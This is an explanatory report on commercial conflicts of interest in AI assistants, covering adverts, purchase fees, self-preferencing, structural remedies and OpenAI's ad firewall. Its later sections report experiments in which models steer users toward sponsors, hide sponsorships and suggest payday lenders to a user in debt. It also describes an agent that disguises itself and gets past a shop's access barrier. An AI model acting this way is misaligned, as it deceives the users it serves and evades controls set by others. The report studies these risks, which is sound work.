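# Separating AI assistants from their makers' advertising and commerce businesses

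## The conflict of interest in an AI assistant, and the possible remedies

An AI assistant is a conversational computer system that answers questions, recommends things and increasingly acts for its user, for example by making purchases. Its maker is the company that builds and runs it, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude or Google for Gemini. Many users pay a subscription or nothing, and makers have begun to look for other sources of revenue. By the end of August 2026, adverts in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026).

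Suppose a user who cares mostly about sound asks an assistant which headphones to buy. Two pairs fit the budget, one with better sound and the other more comfortable. A loyal assistant chooses and advises by the user's own aims, not by what pays the assistant's maker or a third party, so it recommends the pair that sounds better. If it recommends the comfortable pair because the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation, it is steering, which means moving a user towards an option because that option pays the assistant's maker or a sponsor.

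The conflict of interest exists even before the assistant steers anyone. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, says it arises because the maker has a commercial interest in what users do and also controls the training, memory and settings that shape the replies. Lange has in mind mainly the interest in keeping users talking, but the structure is the same when the interest is in selling headphones. The comparison is with fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must by law act in someone else's interest. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the venture does well, because the fault lies in the basis of her decision. Makers owe users no such duty under present law, and an assistant could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out.

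### Three sources of income

Adverts are the most familiar source of the conflict of interest. A headphone brand, for example, pays when its advert appears or when somebody clicks on it. ChatGPT shows adverts below its answers, and OpenAI states that they do not influence the answers.

A fee on purchases ties the maker's income to sales. Shopping sites already charge sellers a share of the price, and *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) observes that a site therefore profits more when the user buys a more expensive version of the same product. OpenAI has changed its plans for purchases in ChatGPT more than once. In September 2025 it announced a checkout inside ChatGPT, but it handed transactions over to partners' apps after hardly any merchants signed up, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. In June 2026 Visa began building its payment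 network into the assistant, according to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026). On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its software agents help users choose products and complete purchases (Slashdot, *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You*, 2026). OpenAI takes no cut for now, Owen (2026) writes in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, though the purchases could become a source of revenue later.

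The maker's own products are the difficult case, because there is no paying sponsor to name. Favouring them over rivals' products on a service that ranks or recommends both is called self-preferencing. Apple, for instance, allegedly reworked its App Store ranking so that a search for music apps put Apple Music first and Spotify 23rd. An assistant can also favour its maker's reputation. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) documents that some systems play down controversies about the companies that created them.

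### How money reaches an answer

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give commercial influence an exact definition. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. Somebody intervenes in the system in a way π, perhaps by adding a paid instruction. The influence of π is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

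or, in words, the chance that the assistant recommends x with the intervention minus the chance without it. If the assistant would have picked the comfortable headphones four times in ten and now picks them seven times in ten, the influence is 0.3. Quite different things can play the part of π.

Training is the deepest way a maker's commercial interests can influence an assistant. A maker trains a model partly by rewarding some replies over others. If clicks, sales or time spent count towards the reward, the resulting preference is spread across the model's parameters and is not written down in any text. Economists have proposed letting advertisers bid to influence a model's fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an already trained model.

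Hidden instructions are cruder and easier to change. Before each reply, software gives the model text that the user normally never sees, containing the maker's standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations, and descriptions of the available tools. One added sentence about a favoured brand can influence every later answer. A note in the assistant's long-term memory can do the same for months, at no cost per reply, and does not expire on its own.

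Advertisers can influence an assistant's answers through the documents it retrieves, without any change to the model. Many assistants look documents up before answering: the software scores each one for relevance and passes the best few to the model. If the score also counts a sponsor's bid, a flattering review of the sponsor's product can displace a critical test. The model may then give a biased answer even though it summarises the documents accurately.

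An assistant can also steer a buyer without saying anything false, through the order in which it presents products and what it leaves out. It can name the comfortable headphones first, dwell on their padding, and omit the better-sounding pair. Qiu and Mei note that existing measures of answer quality catch distorted facts but mostly miss omitted alternatives.

An assistant's questions can influence a user's choice even before it recommends anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives a numerical example with headphones. Pair A scores 9 out of 10 on one quality (here called sound), 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life, and costs 103. Pair B scores 4, 10 and 6, and costs 114. The assistant asks which matters more, comfort or battery life. A user who puts 68% of the weight on sound, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life truthfully answers "comfort".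 The recommender then picks pair B, which is worth 0.525 to this user on Li's scale, against 0.760 for pair A. Another user, with 68% of the weight on comfort, would give the same answer and would be right to get pair B, so a reader could not tell the two conversations apart.

Li then had a language model write the questions for 40 test cases with simulated shoppers. After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. A mild prompt, which mentioned that the platform benefited from one product but told the model to stay helpful, did not change this. Explicit orders to ask about the sponsored product's strength and skip the rival's raised the share to 70%, leaving the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Questions can therefore steer recommendations when a model is told to use them that way, but the experiment gives no evidence that models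 do so without such orders. Li also invented the shoppers' preferences.

Selling the follow-up prompts that a platform offers its users is of commercial interest. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) worked out at Google Research how a platform could do this, though they make no claims about their employers' plans. In their example, a user asks about running shoes, and the platform can suggest either "I am looking for trail running shoes" or "I am an experienced trail runner". The first prompt is worth $24 on average to advertisers and the second $20.25, so the platform offers the first. The user's benefit affects this calculation only through the likelihood of a click or a purchase. Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, experimented with sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly stopped.

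Finally, an assistant that makes purchases must use an outside checkout service or its maker's own, and that choice determines which shops it considers. The user never sees a shop that the assistant doesn't query, whereas a rival demoted by a search engine still appears further down the page.

### Why one fluent answer hides bias

On a page of links, users can see some evidence of slant. They can notice that the top result is labelled as an advert, scroll past it and compare the others. An AI assistant's single answer combines the choice of product, the choice of evidence and the wording, and the user never sees what the same model would have written without the sponsor. Qiu and Mei write that "users cannot discount what they cannot perceive", and even a user who suspects influence cannot tell how much to correct for it.

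Inspectors also have trouble detecting slanted advice. Li asked another model to judge 20 of the recommendations that followed slanted questions, and it rated all 20 consistent with the conversation, though five had left the simulated shopper appreciably worse off. A separate check of whether the question had covered the real trade-off flagged all 20, so an inspector who examines the whole exchange can catch this trick. Framing and omission are harder to catch, because models have slants that nobody paid for and there is no agreed neutral answer to measure against.

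The conflict of interest does not prove that makers act on it. Qiu and Mei surveyed the official documents of the main services in May 2026. The documents described adverts that users can see and tell apart from the answer, and no maker disclosed an auction for places inside the text. The legal question is how far to rely on makers' restraint when users cannot check it.

### The remedies, from weakest to strongest

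| Remedy | What the law requires | What can still bend the headphones answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The maker tells the user about payments and about its own products | All the same incentives; the user has to do the discounting |
| Conduct rule | The maker behaves in a set way, whatever it owns. A neutrality rule, one kind of conduct rule, demands the same criteria for own, paying and non-paying options | Breaches that nobody detects |
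| Firewall | An internal barrier stops information or influence passing between, say, advert sales and the assistant team | Managers and profit targets above the barrier |
| Functional separation | The two businesses stay in one company with separate staff, systems, data and incentives | The company's overall interest |
| Legal separation | The two businesses are different legal entities and may share an owner | The owner's interest in both |
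| Ownership separation | The two businesses have different owners | Contracts between them |

Functional, legal and ownership separation are all forms of structural separation, which governs what a company may own or run together rather than how it must behave.

Disclosure works well for a boxed advert, which can be labelled, but badly when an assistant leaves a product out of its recommendations. Neutrality rules cover such omissions in principle, but somebody must then prove what the neutral answer would have been. Firewalls and separate teams try to keep the conflict away from the people who make the decisions. Lange recommends a version for assistants in which the teams responsible for engagement and retention do not control training and evaluation. Lange also argues that separation is harder for assistants than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is distinct from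 her advice, whereas a commercial assistant's engagement figures are very close to the target its maker trains it towards. Lange concludes that if makers cannot separate the two, the conflicted activity must stop. This concern is strongest for engagement, because advert revenue and purchase fees are easier to keep out of training, provided that someone can inspect what goes into it.

A payment ban is separate from this range of remedies. It would bar an adviser, whoever owns it, from taking money from the sellers of what it recommends. This would stop the headphone brand's fee but leave the maker free to push its own headphones. Ownership separation, by contrast, would take the headphone business away from the maker but, unless the law adds something, let an independent assistant company accept payment from every brand. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes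 a narrower remedy, which would keep the user's adviser out of selling and give merchants a separate, openly commercial agent to close the sale.

### Khan's case for separation

The most influential modern argument for the strongest remedies comes from Lina Khan, an American legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) examines Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple, each of which ran a platform and sold its own goods or services on it. Khan argues that separation removes the incentive to discriminate against rivals on the platform, instead of punishing the results of discrimination. She treats whether a company has already abused its position as secondary, because having both the incentive and the ability to do so is enough of a threat.

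Khan's other main point is that enforcing a rule against owning two businesses takes far less monitoring than enforcing a rule about how to run them. When the US communications regulator separated telephone companies from data processing in the early 1970s, it argued that favouritism could be too subtle even for the victim to notice. Conduct cases are also slow. In June 2011 the news company Bloomberg complained that the cable operator Comcast had breached a merger condition by grouping Bloomberg's channel unfavourably, and the regulator took more than two years to reach a final decision.

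Khan's point about enforcement applies especially well to assistants, because a user who is shown one pair of headphones can't tell whether the answer was steered. The rest of the argument applies less well. The victims in Khan's account are mostly rival sellers, and the harm is mostly to innovation. The remedy also covers only dominant platforms, but a small assistant with many competitors can favor its maker over its users just as much.

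The history of American railroads shows why separation is appealing and why it is hard to enforce. By 1900 a handful of railroads controlled the market for anthracite, a hard coal, and independent mines could not get enough wagons. Congress responded in 1906 with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act, which barred a railroad from carrying between states any goods, except timber, that it had mined or made, or in which it had any interest "direct or indirect". Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry the coal of a genuinely separate company in which it held shares. Justice Harlan, dissenting, warned that railroads would defeat the law "by one device or another". In 1915 the Court ruled that a railroad was not dealing at arm's length with a coal company whose president was also the railroad's vice president, and which shared directors and an office building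 with the railroad. Breaking up a holding company that owned both a railroad and a coal company took another case, in 1920.

The line was supposed to need little policing, but it kept the courts busy for more than a decade. The weak spot was that legal separation still allows a shared owner. Contracts were another weakness, because a railroad could use an exclusive contract to get what the clause forbade it to get by ownership, as the Court recognised in 1920. A payment ban would have to close that gap for assistants.

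### What separation costs

The standard objection to separation is that one company can sometimes serve buyers more cheaply than two. The textbook reason is double marginalisation, in which two firms in a chain each add a markup. Suppose a pair of headphones costs 20 to make, and the number of buyers is 100 minus the price. A single company that makes and sells them earns most at a price of 60, where it sells 40 pairs at a margin of 40 each, for a profit of 1,600. If the company is split, the manufacturer earns most by charging the shop 60, and the shop then earns most by charging 80. Only 20 people buy, each paying a third more, and the two firms together earn 1,200.

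An assistant that took a fee on each sale could add a second markup to the seller's own. The resulting loss arises only if both firms have the power to set prices and the fee rises with each unit sold, so a flat annual fee would not cause it. Khan accepts that separation has this cost and others, such as weakening a platform's incentive to invest in neighbouring markets, but weighs them against the innovation that outside firms would attempt once the platform could no longer copy or bury them. The balance depends on the size of each effect, and Khan accepts that closer study may find few markets where separation is justified.

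For assistants, the more pressing drawback of separation concerns adverts. Ji and colleagues model a single maker that chooses the quality of its service, the quantity of adverts and the subscription price. Without adverts, the maker profits most by offering nothing useful to the people who value the service least. Adverts make some of them profitable to serve. Other users lose because the partly advert-funded plans get worse, and with a poorer alternative available, the maker can charge subscribers more for the same advert-free service. In some versions of the model, consumers as a group do better under a moderate cap on adverts than under either no limit or a ban. The maker in the model has no competitors, and a rival's cheaper plan would presumably limit what it could charge subscribers. A total ban would still first hurt the people least willing to pay for an assistant.

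## How ChatGPT keeps adverts apart from answers, and what other makers do

OpenAI defends adverts in ChatGPT on much the same ground, that they fund access for people who won't or can't buy a subscription. In January 2026, before the adverts began, it published a set of advertising principles, of which "answer independence" matters most for loyalty. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), its announcement of 9 February, OpenAI promised that adverts do not influence answers, that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it labels every advert and keeps it separate from the reply.

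The test started that day in the United States, with logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. Business and education customers and people on more expensive plans see no adverts. Free users can switch adverts off, but they get fewer messages a day and lose some tools, such as image generation.

### From a test to 89 countries

Canada, Australia and New Zealand came next, then Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. Another 31 European markets followed on 24 August, according to O'Sullivan's *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (2026). In those markets, the adverts initially depend only on the topic of the conversation, and OpenAI needs the user's consent to personalise them further. By late October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

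Revenue grew quickly as adverts reached more countries. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adverts were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year within six weeks of the pilot. When OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it also said that it had tens of thousands of advertisers and that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for results such as sales.

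OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from adverts in 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is running a mature advertising operation just 6 months after launch*. If the $1 billion rate was the highest so far, adverts had earned less than $0.6 billion by the end of August, so OpenAI would need about $1.9 billion in the last four months of the year, nearly six times the August pace. In November it signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused advert space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The need to grow this quickly gives OpenAI reasons to reconsider any rule that limits what it can sell.

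OpenAI revised its advertising rules four times between March and mid-August, according to Southern (2026), *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The August change let some health and finance companies advertise. Adverts still may not appear beside sensitive conversations, and political advertising is still forbidden. The rule about conversations has also become a little looser. In February it excluded "sensitive or regulated topics like health". The current version, in OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, drops "regulated" and changes "health" to "personal health". A general question about vitamins might be excluded under the February wording but not under the current one.

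OpenAI also changed how it ranks adverts. In February it wrote that when several advertisers competed, it would show the one most relevant to the chat first. Its help page now lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as ranking factors.

### How the system chooses an advert

OpenAI described in October 2026 how ChatGPT keeps adverts apart from answers. Suppose a user asks for headphones under $120, mostly for listening to cello recordings on the train.

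1. **Retrieval.** The advert system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another. It uses them to pull possible adverts out of an index.
2. **Nomination.** A language model trained for this job reads the chat and puts forward candidates. It takes in several turns of the conversation, as Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports, so "under $120" still counts three messages later.
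3. **Checks.** Separate filters test each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, watch budgets and remove duplicates.
4. **Auction.** An auction tool, and not the language model, settles the placement and the price.
5. **Last check.** The system drops an advert that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advert appears below the reply.

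The edition of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* written for advertisers describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. It doesn't give the weights. In the textbook version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. For example, if the maker of the comfortable headphones bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, its score is 2.0. If the maker of the better-sounding pair bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, its score is 2.4, so it wins and pays $2.50 a click, since 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0. If the first company raises its bid to $7, its score rises to 2.8 and it takes the slot, whereas under February's wording the higher bid would have made no difference.

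Advertisers have less control over which conversations their adverts appear in than they do in ordinary search advertising. They can supply "context hints" about suitable conversations, but the system matches adverts to queries that it writes itself. Advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report on individual prompts, according to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026). This protects users' privacy, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check how the system interprets a conversation. The marketing software firm SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial search terms through ChatGPT and got an advert for 25.94% of them. About one advert in seven was for the wrong topic (SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*).

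### What the firewall blocks

ChatGPT's adverts use separate services, models and code from those that write the reply, so the answer still arrives on time if the advert system is slow or fails. More importantly, the answering model normally has no information about which advert will appear beneath its text. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can't access an advert unless the user shares it through a menu option called "Ask ChatGPT".

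This closes two of the routes by which a sponsor could influence an answer, the model's hidden instructions and the documents it retrieves. This matters because researchers have found that most models comply when an operator nudges them towards a sponsor. Outside observers have found nothing that contradicts OpenAI's account of where adverts appear, and every advert in SE Ranking's sample was below the answer.

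Of the possible remedies, OpenAI has built a firewall and about half of a functional separation. The systems are separate but share management. One vice-president, Benji Shomair, runs the advertising, commerce, apps and subscriptions businesses, according to Shopifreaks. OpenAI has published nothing that gives the people who train ChatGPT a budget or chain of command protected from revenue targets.

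The October description also covers only what happens after a user presses send, not how OpenAI decides which version of the answering model to release. If users liked two candidate versions equally but one brought up products more often, that version would create more conversations in which OpenAI could sell adverts, and executives choosing between the two could see this in the revenue figures. The assistant could therefore come to mention products more often without any advertiser influencing it or any particular brand gaining. OpenAI's principles do address this, promising not to optimise for time spent and to put user trust "over revenue". But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has tilted the answers without access to the training data or the fine-tuning. There is no evidence that it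 has.

The barrier is also designed to let information pass one way, from conversations to the advert system. That system reads the current conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, and can draw on past chats and memory if the user has personalisation switched on. Advertisers receive only totals of views and clicks. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), the news site 404 Media bought adverts in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising codes, which OpenAI matches to its users. OpenAI replied that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to aim adverts at a list, and can't see who matched.

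So ChatGPT may recommend the better-sounding headphones for good reasons and, right underneath, show an advert for the comfortable pair, which a system picked using everything the user said about long train journeys. The answer would still serve the user's interests, but whether the screen as a whole does depends on how well people discount a labelled advert.

OpenAI could still change its mind. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, written the day after the launch, the technology journalist Battelle (2026) compared the pledges with the company's stated intention to add formats and "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers", and saw a very large loophole. Changes over the next eight months partly support him. OpenAI began using bids in ranking adverts, admitted advertisers from regulated industries, and started showing adverts while ChatGPT draws a picture, a format introduced in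 *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). But the promise about answers was worded the same in October as in February. Under American consumer law, a company risks a deception case if it breaks such a promise while still making it, but runs much less risk if it openly withdraws the promise.

Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began trying out with some American advertisers in September, may be the nearest thing to a test of that promise. *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced the feature, which lets a user who clicks on an advert talk to an AI agent that the business sponsors. 최 (2026) reported for a Korean news site, in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, that the chat carries a clear advertising label and that OpenAI says it runs separately from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. This is close to the remedy in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, except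 that one company runs both the adviser and the selling agent in the same app, and the user moves from one to the other with a tap.

### The refusal of rivals' adverts

In September 2026 OpenAI told some business partners that it would no longer accept adverts in ChatGPT for image or audio generators, which compete directly with its own products. *OpenAI切断Adobe等企业在ChatGPT投放部分竞品AI产品广告* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI had not announced the rule or added it to its public advertising policy, and that the rule surprised existing advertisers. One of them was Adobe, which sells such tools. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that Adobe had been among the first companies to advertise in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had named it as a technology partner in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*.

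This is self-preferencing in the advert slot. OpenAI ranks paying companies' offers, and it shut out one set of companies because they compete with it. Its own image generator needs no advert because it is built into the chat window. ChatGPT's answers can still mention Adobe's when a user asks for the best tool for retouching a photograph, and nobody has reported that the ban changed such answers.

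Users lose little directly, because nobody should rely on an advert slot for balanced advice. Adobe loses access to an audience of more than a billion people, though plenty of businesses refuse competitors' adverts without scandal. The episode still shows a limit of the firewall between adverts and answers. The firewall worked as before but could not prevent the ban, because the decision came from people above it who are responsible for both the image generator and advert sales. OpenAI gave up revenue to protect a product, in a year when it badly needed the revenue. Yicai points out that the cost will grow if OpenAI extends the ban to other kinds of rival. A neutrality rule that covered only the answers would not prevent such a ban, and neither would a rule against accepting payment, since OpenAI is refusing payment.

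### Who sees the adverts

The best outside evidence on the system is an audit that Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) presented in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The study, with Ro Encarnación as a fourth author, came out in August, and Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes its design. The team ran a "sock puppet" audit, in which researchers create fake users and compare what a system shows them. They used neighbourhood characteristics to make 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers.

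That is fewer than three adverts per hundred conversations, far below SE Ranking's one in four. The two figures don't conflict, because SE Ranking used only commercial search terms.

Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to see adverts. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% (an odds ratio of 0.98) for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that pattern held over the whole range, the odds for an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $100,000 would be about 36% of those for an account from a $50,000 neighbourhood, because 0.98^50 is about 0.36. The relationship held across racial groups. The researchers found no significant link between race and adverts, though they warn that the sample was too small to settle the question.

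The study doesn't establish why income mattered. The simulated accounts may have held different conversations, advertisers may have aimed at particular groups, or the system may give some audiences more weight than others. The study contains no evidence that OpenAI chose to target poorer people. But it does add to a worry about the pricing, because the people least able to pay to avoid adverts are on the plans that carry them, and among accounts that could see adverts, the poorer ones saw more.

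The researchers found that the adverts were clearly separated from ChatGPT's replies. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and retail and information businesses accounted for about 57% of them. An advert for a shop competes less directly with ChatGPT's advice than an advert for headphones it didn't recommend would. But the audit did not compare answers with and without an advertiser in the market, so it can't show whether advertising influenced the answers.

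### Fees on purchases

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once seemed to prefer purchase fees to adverts. In an interview quoted by DesignRush, he said he would be happier with something like a 2% fee on goods people found through ChatGPT's research tool and then bought, as long as OpenAI never took money to change placement.

The checkout that OpenAI announced in September 2025 followed that idea quite closely. A user who asked for a product could buy it in the chat by pressing a button and confirming the address and payment. ChatGPT passed the order to the merchant, who took the payment, shipped the goods and dealt with returns. The merchant paid OpenAI a fee on each completed sale, reportedly 4% for shops that use Shopify's software. At that rate, OpenAI would have made $4 on a $100 pair of headphones bought inside ChatGPT, and nothing if the user had clicked through and bought them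 on the shop's own site.

At launch OpenAI said that the fee did not raise prices for users and that products with the checkout got no preference in results. But when several merchants sold the same product, their ranking depended on price, availability, quality and whether the merchant had the checkout switched on. OpenAI's explanation was convenience. Buying in one place is easier, though the checkout also earned OpenAI money. Anyone enforcing a neutrality rule would have had to decide how much more it was worth paying for that convenience, and could not have judged from the ranking alone whether OpenAI had weighed it fairly.

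The fee hardly mattered before OpenAI handed transactions over to partners' apps, and ChatGPT Wallet charges no fee for now. OpenAI currently earns money from the adverts beside a recommendation, not from the sale that follows. Adverts are easier to police than fees because they are labelled. If OpenAI starts charging for purchases, separating adverts from answers won't help much, because the fee would be tied to the recommendation itself.

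### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google already relied on search adverts and extended them to its AI products. It put adverts in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and in eleven more countries by December. According to company documents that Qiu and Mei collected, these adverts can appear above the summary, below it and in some markets inside it, and they come from the same auction as ordinary search adverts. ChatGPT doesn't sell adverts inside its answers. In AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, SE Ranking found adverts on 29.45% of commercial queries, and 71.1% of those adverts came as two offers side by side. A ChatGPT advert appears alone, so a user can compare it only with the answer.

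Google argues that people who search for something to buy want to find businesses, and that adverts help them do it. But in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for adverts in its Gemini assistant app, and wondered how adverts would fit with an assistant that people have to trust. This distinction between search and Gemini is hard to maintain when AI Mode in Google Search answers many of the same questions in much the same way. Google also owns a travel search service, a shopping service, YouTube and a payment system, so even an assistant without adverts could favour many of Google's own products.

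Microsoft has sold adverts in its chat assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023, when it was still Bing Chat. Copilot's adverts are labelled and separated from the main response, and a short passage of generated text connects each one to what the user has asked. Microsoft tells advertisers that what somebody wants is clearer from a conversation than from a few keywords. This is a fair explanation of why the adverts are valuable, and it means they would be more valuable if the assistant coaxed more detail out of its users.

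Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In the company's own example, someone who chats about hiking may later see adverts for boots. Meta says this makes what people see more relevant. It excludes topics such as religion, health and political views, and it didn't initially introduce the change in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Advertisers have no part in writing the assistant's replies, so a rule about answers wouldn't prohibit the practice, and a label on the advert wouldn't tell the user that it was based on a conversation. The conflict of interest is in the assistant's questions, because a maker that earns money from what people disclose has a reason to keep them talking about themselves. Only a barrier that stops data passing from the assistant to the advert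 business would remove that reason. OpenAI's firewall instead stops adverts from influencing answers.

### Makers that refuse adverts

Anthropic announced on 4 February 2026, five days before ChatGPT's test began, that Claude would stay free of adverts. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on replies and product placements that the user hasn't asked for. Its main argument was that adverts change an assistant's incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no advertisers can explore possible causes, such as stress, illness or too much coffee, while one funded by adverts has a reason to try to sell something. Anthropic added that even adverts kept apart from the replies would push a company to optimise for engagement. It earns its money from subscriptions and business customers instead, and promised to explain any change to the policy.

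Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to serve billions who can't pay for subscriptions. Both companies are partly right. Anthropic does offer a free plan, but its paying customers have to fund it, which limits how generous it can be, and Ji and colleagues' model suggests that a ban on adverts would first hurt the people least willing to pay. However, OpenAI's firewall leaves in place the incentive that Anthropic describes. Neither policy addresses the maker's interest in its own products. Refusing to sell adverts gives Anthropic no reason to recommend a rival's coding tool over its own, and its promise is as voluntary as OpenAI's.

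Unlike OpenAI, Perplexity moved away from adverts, dropping its sponsored questions. Its executives said in February 2026 that users need to believe they are getting the best possible answer, and that adverts would make them doubt it. The company turned to subscriptions and to agents that carry out tasks for users, including shopping.

### Amazon's assistant and Perplexity's agent

That put it in competition with Amazon, whose assistant has been part of its shop from the start. Amazon introduced the assistant, Rufus, in 2024 to answer questions inside its store, where it sells its own goods, takes commission from outside sellers and runs an advertising business that brought in about $56 billion that year. It has also placed adverts in Rufus. In October 2025 Amazon told investors that shoppers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that the assistant was on course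 to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. People who consult a shopping assistant are presumably closer to buying anyway, so the 60% doesn't measure how much Rufus persuades them. Amazon says it offers the assistant to make shopping easier. Rufus is plainly not an independent adviser, and a user who asks it for headphones won't learn that another shop sells them for less unless Amazon chooses to include that information.

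Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account, find a product and buy it. Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025, accusing it of breaking computer fraud law by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon said it had asked Perplexity to stop, and that Perplexity got round a technical barrier within a day of Amazon putting it up in August 2025. Amazon also argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision on whether to admit them, and that Comet worsened the service customers received and put their data at risk.

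Perplexity answered that the agent should have the same access as the user because it uses the user's password and follows the user's orders. It accused Amazon of caring more about showing people adverts and sponsored results than about letting them buy things easily. Amazon does have a commercial interest here, because an agent that goes straight to the better product skips the sponsored listings above it, and sellers won't pay for listings that no person sees. Amazon's security complaint may still be sound. An agent that handles passwords and payment cards is a target for fraud, which is harder for a shop to spot if it can't tell software from a customer.

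In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that the customers' permission wasn't enough. An appeals court then put the order on hold while Perplexity appealed.

The case shows a gap in the argument for ownership separation. Perplexity has no shop and no longer sells adverts, so it is roughly the kind of maker that separation is meant to produce. Yet it can choose headphones in the user's interest only from shops that admit its agent, and the largest shop has its own assistant. Separation would also need a rule requiring shops to admit outside agents on fair terms, and someone would have to monitor shops' conduct to enforce it.

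## Experiments on whether assistants favour sponsors and their own makers

The case for separating an AI assistant from its maker's other businesses rests partly on the claim that assistants favour whoever pays. Researchers have tested this mostly by building mock shops and booking services in which a language model advises customers and is given a reason to prefer one option. A model may favour a product because a company has instructed it to, because its training biased it, or because a seller has tampered with the material it reads. Separation would help a good deal with a maker's instructions, but much less with bias from training or tampering by sellers.

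### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families as agents for a flight-booking company. A user asked for a flight on a fixed route and date. The agent could offer a cheap one, or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much and earned the company a commission. The agent had hidden instructions to prioritise the sponsoring airlines, worded as a suggestion so that a model could put the user first without disobeying. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that existing brand preferences would not affect the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

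Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time, and two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference. In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the agent brought up the sponsored one anyway and, if so, whether it mentioned the sponsorship. They also tested how models advised a user in serious financial trouble when instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short and very expensive loans, if this was "necessary for the user's benefit".

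| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Kept quiet about the sponsorship when bringing up a flight nobody asked for | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the most loyal to users of these four models in choosing flights and the only one to leave out the lenders, but it had the highest rate of concealed sponsorship in the study. A regulator who tested only one of these behaviours could easily approve the wrong model. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers from any model. A rule against false claims would therefore not have caught any of the bias towards sponsors, though Wu and colleagues think hiding a sponsorship could break American rules on deception.

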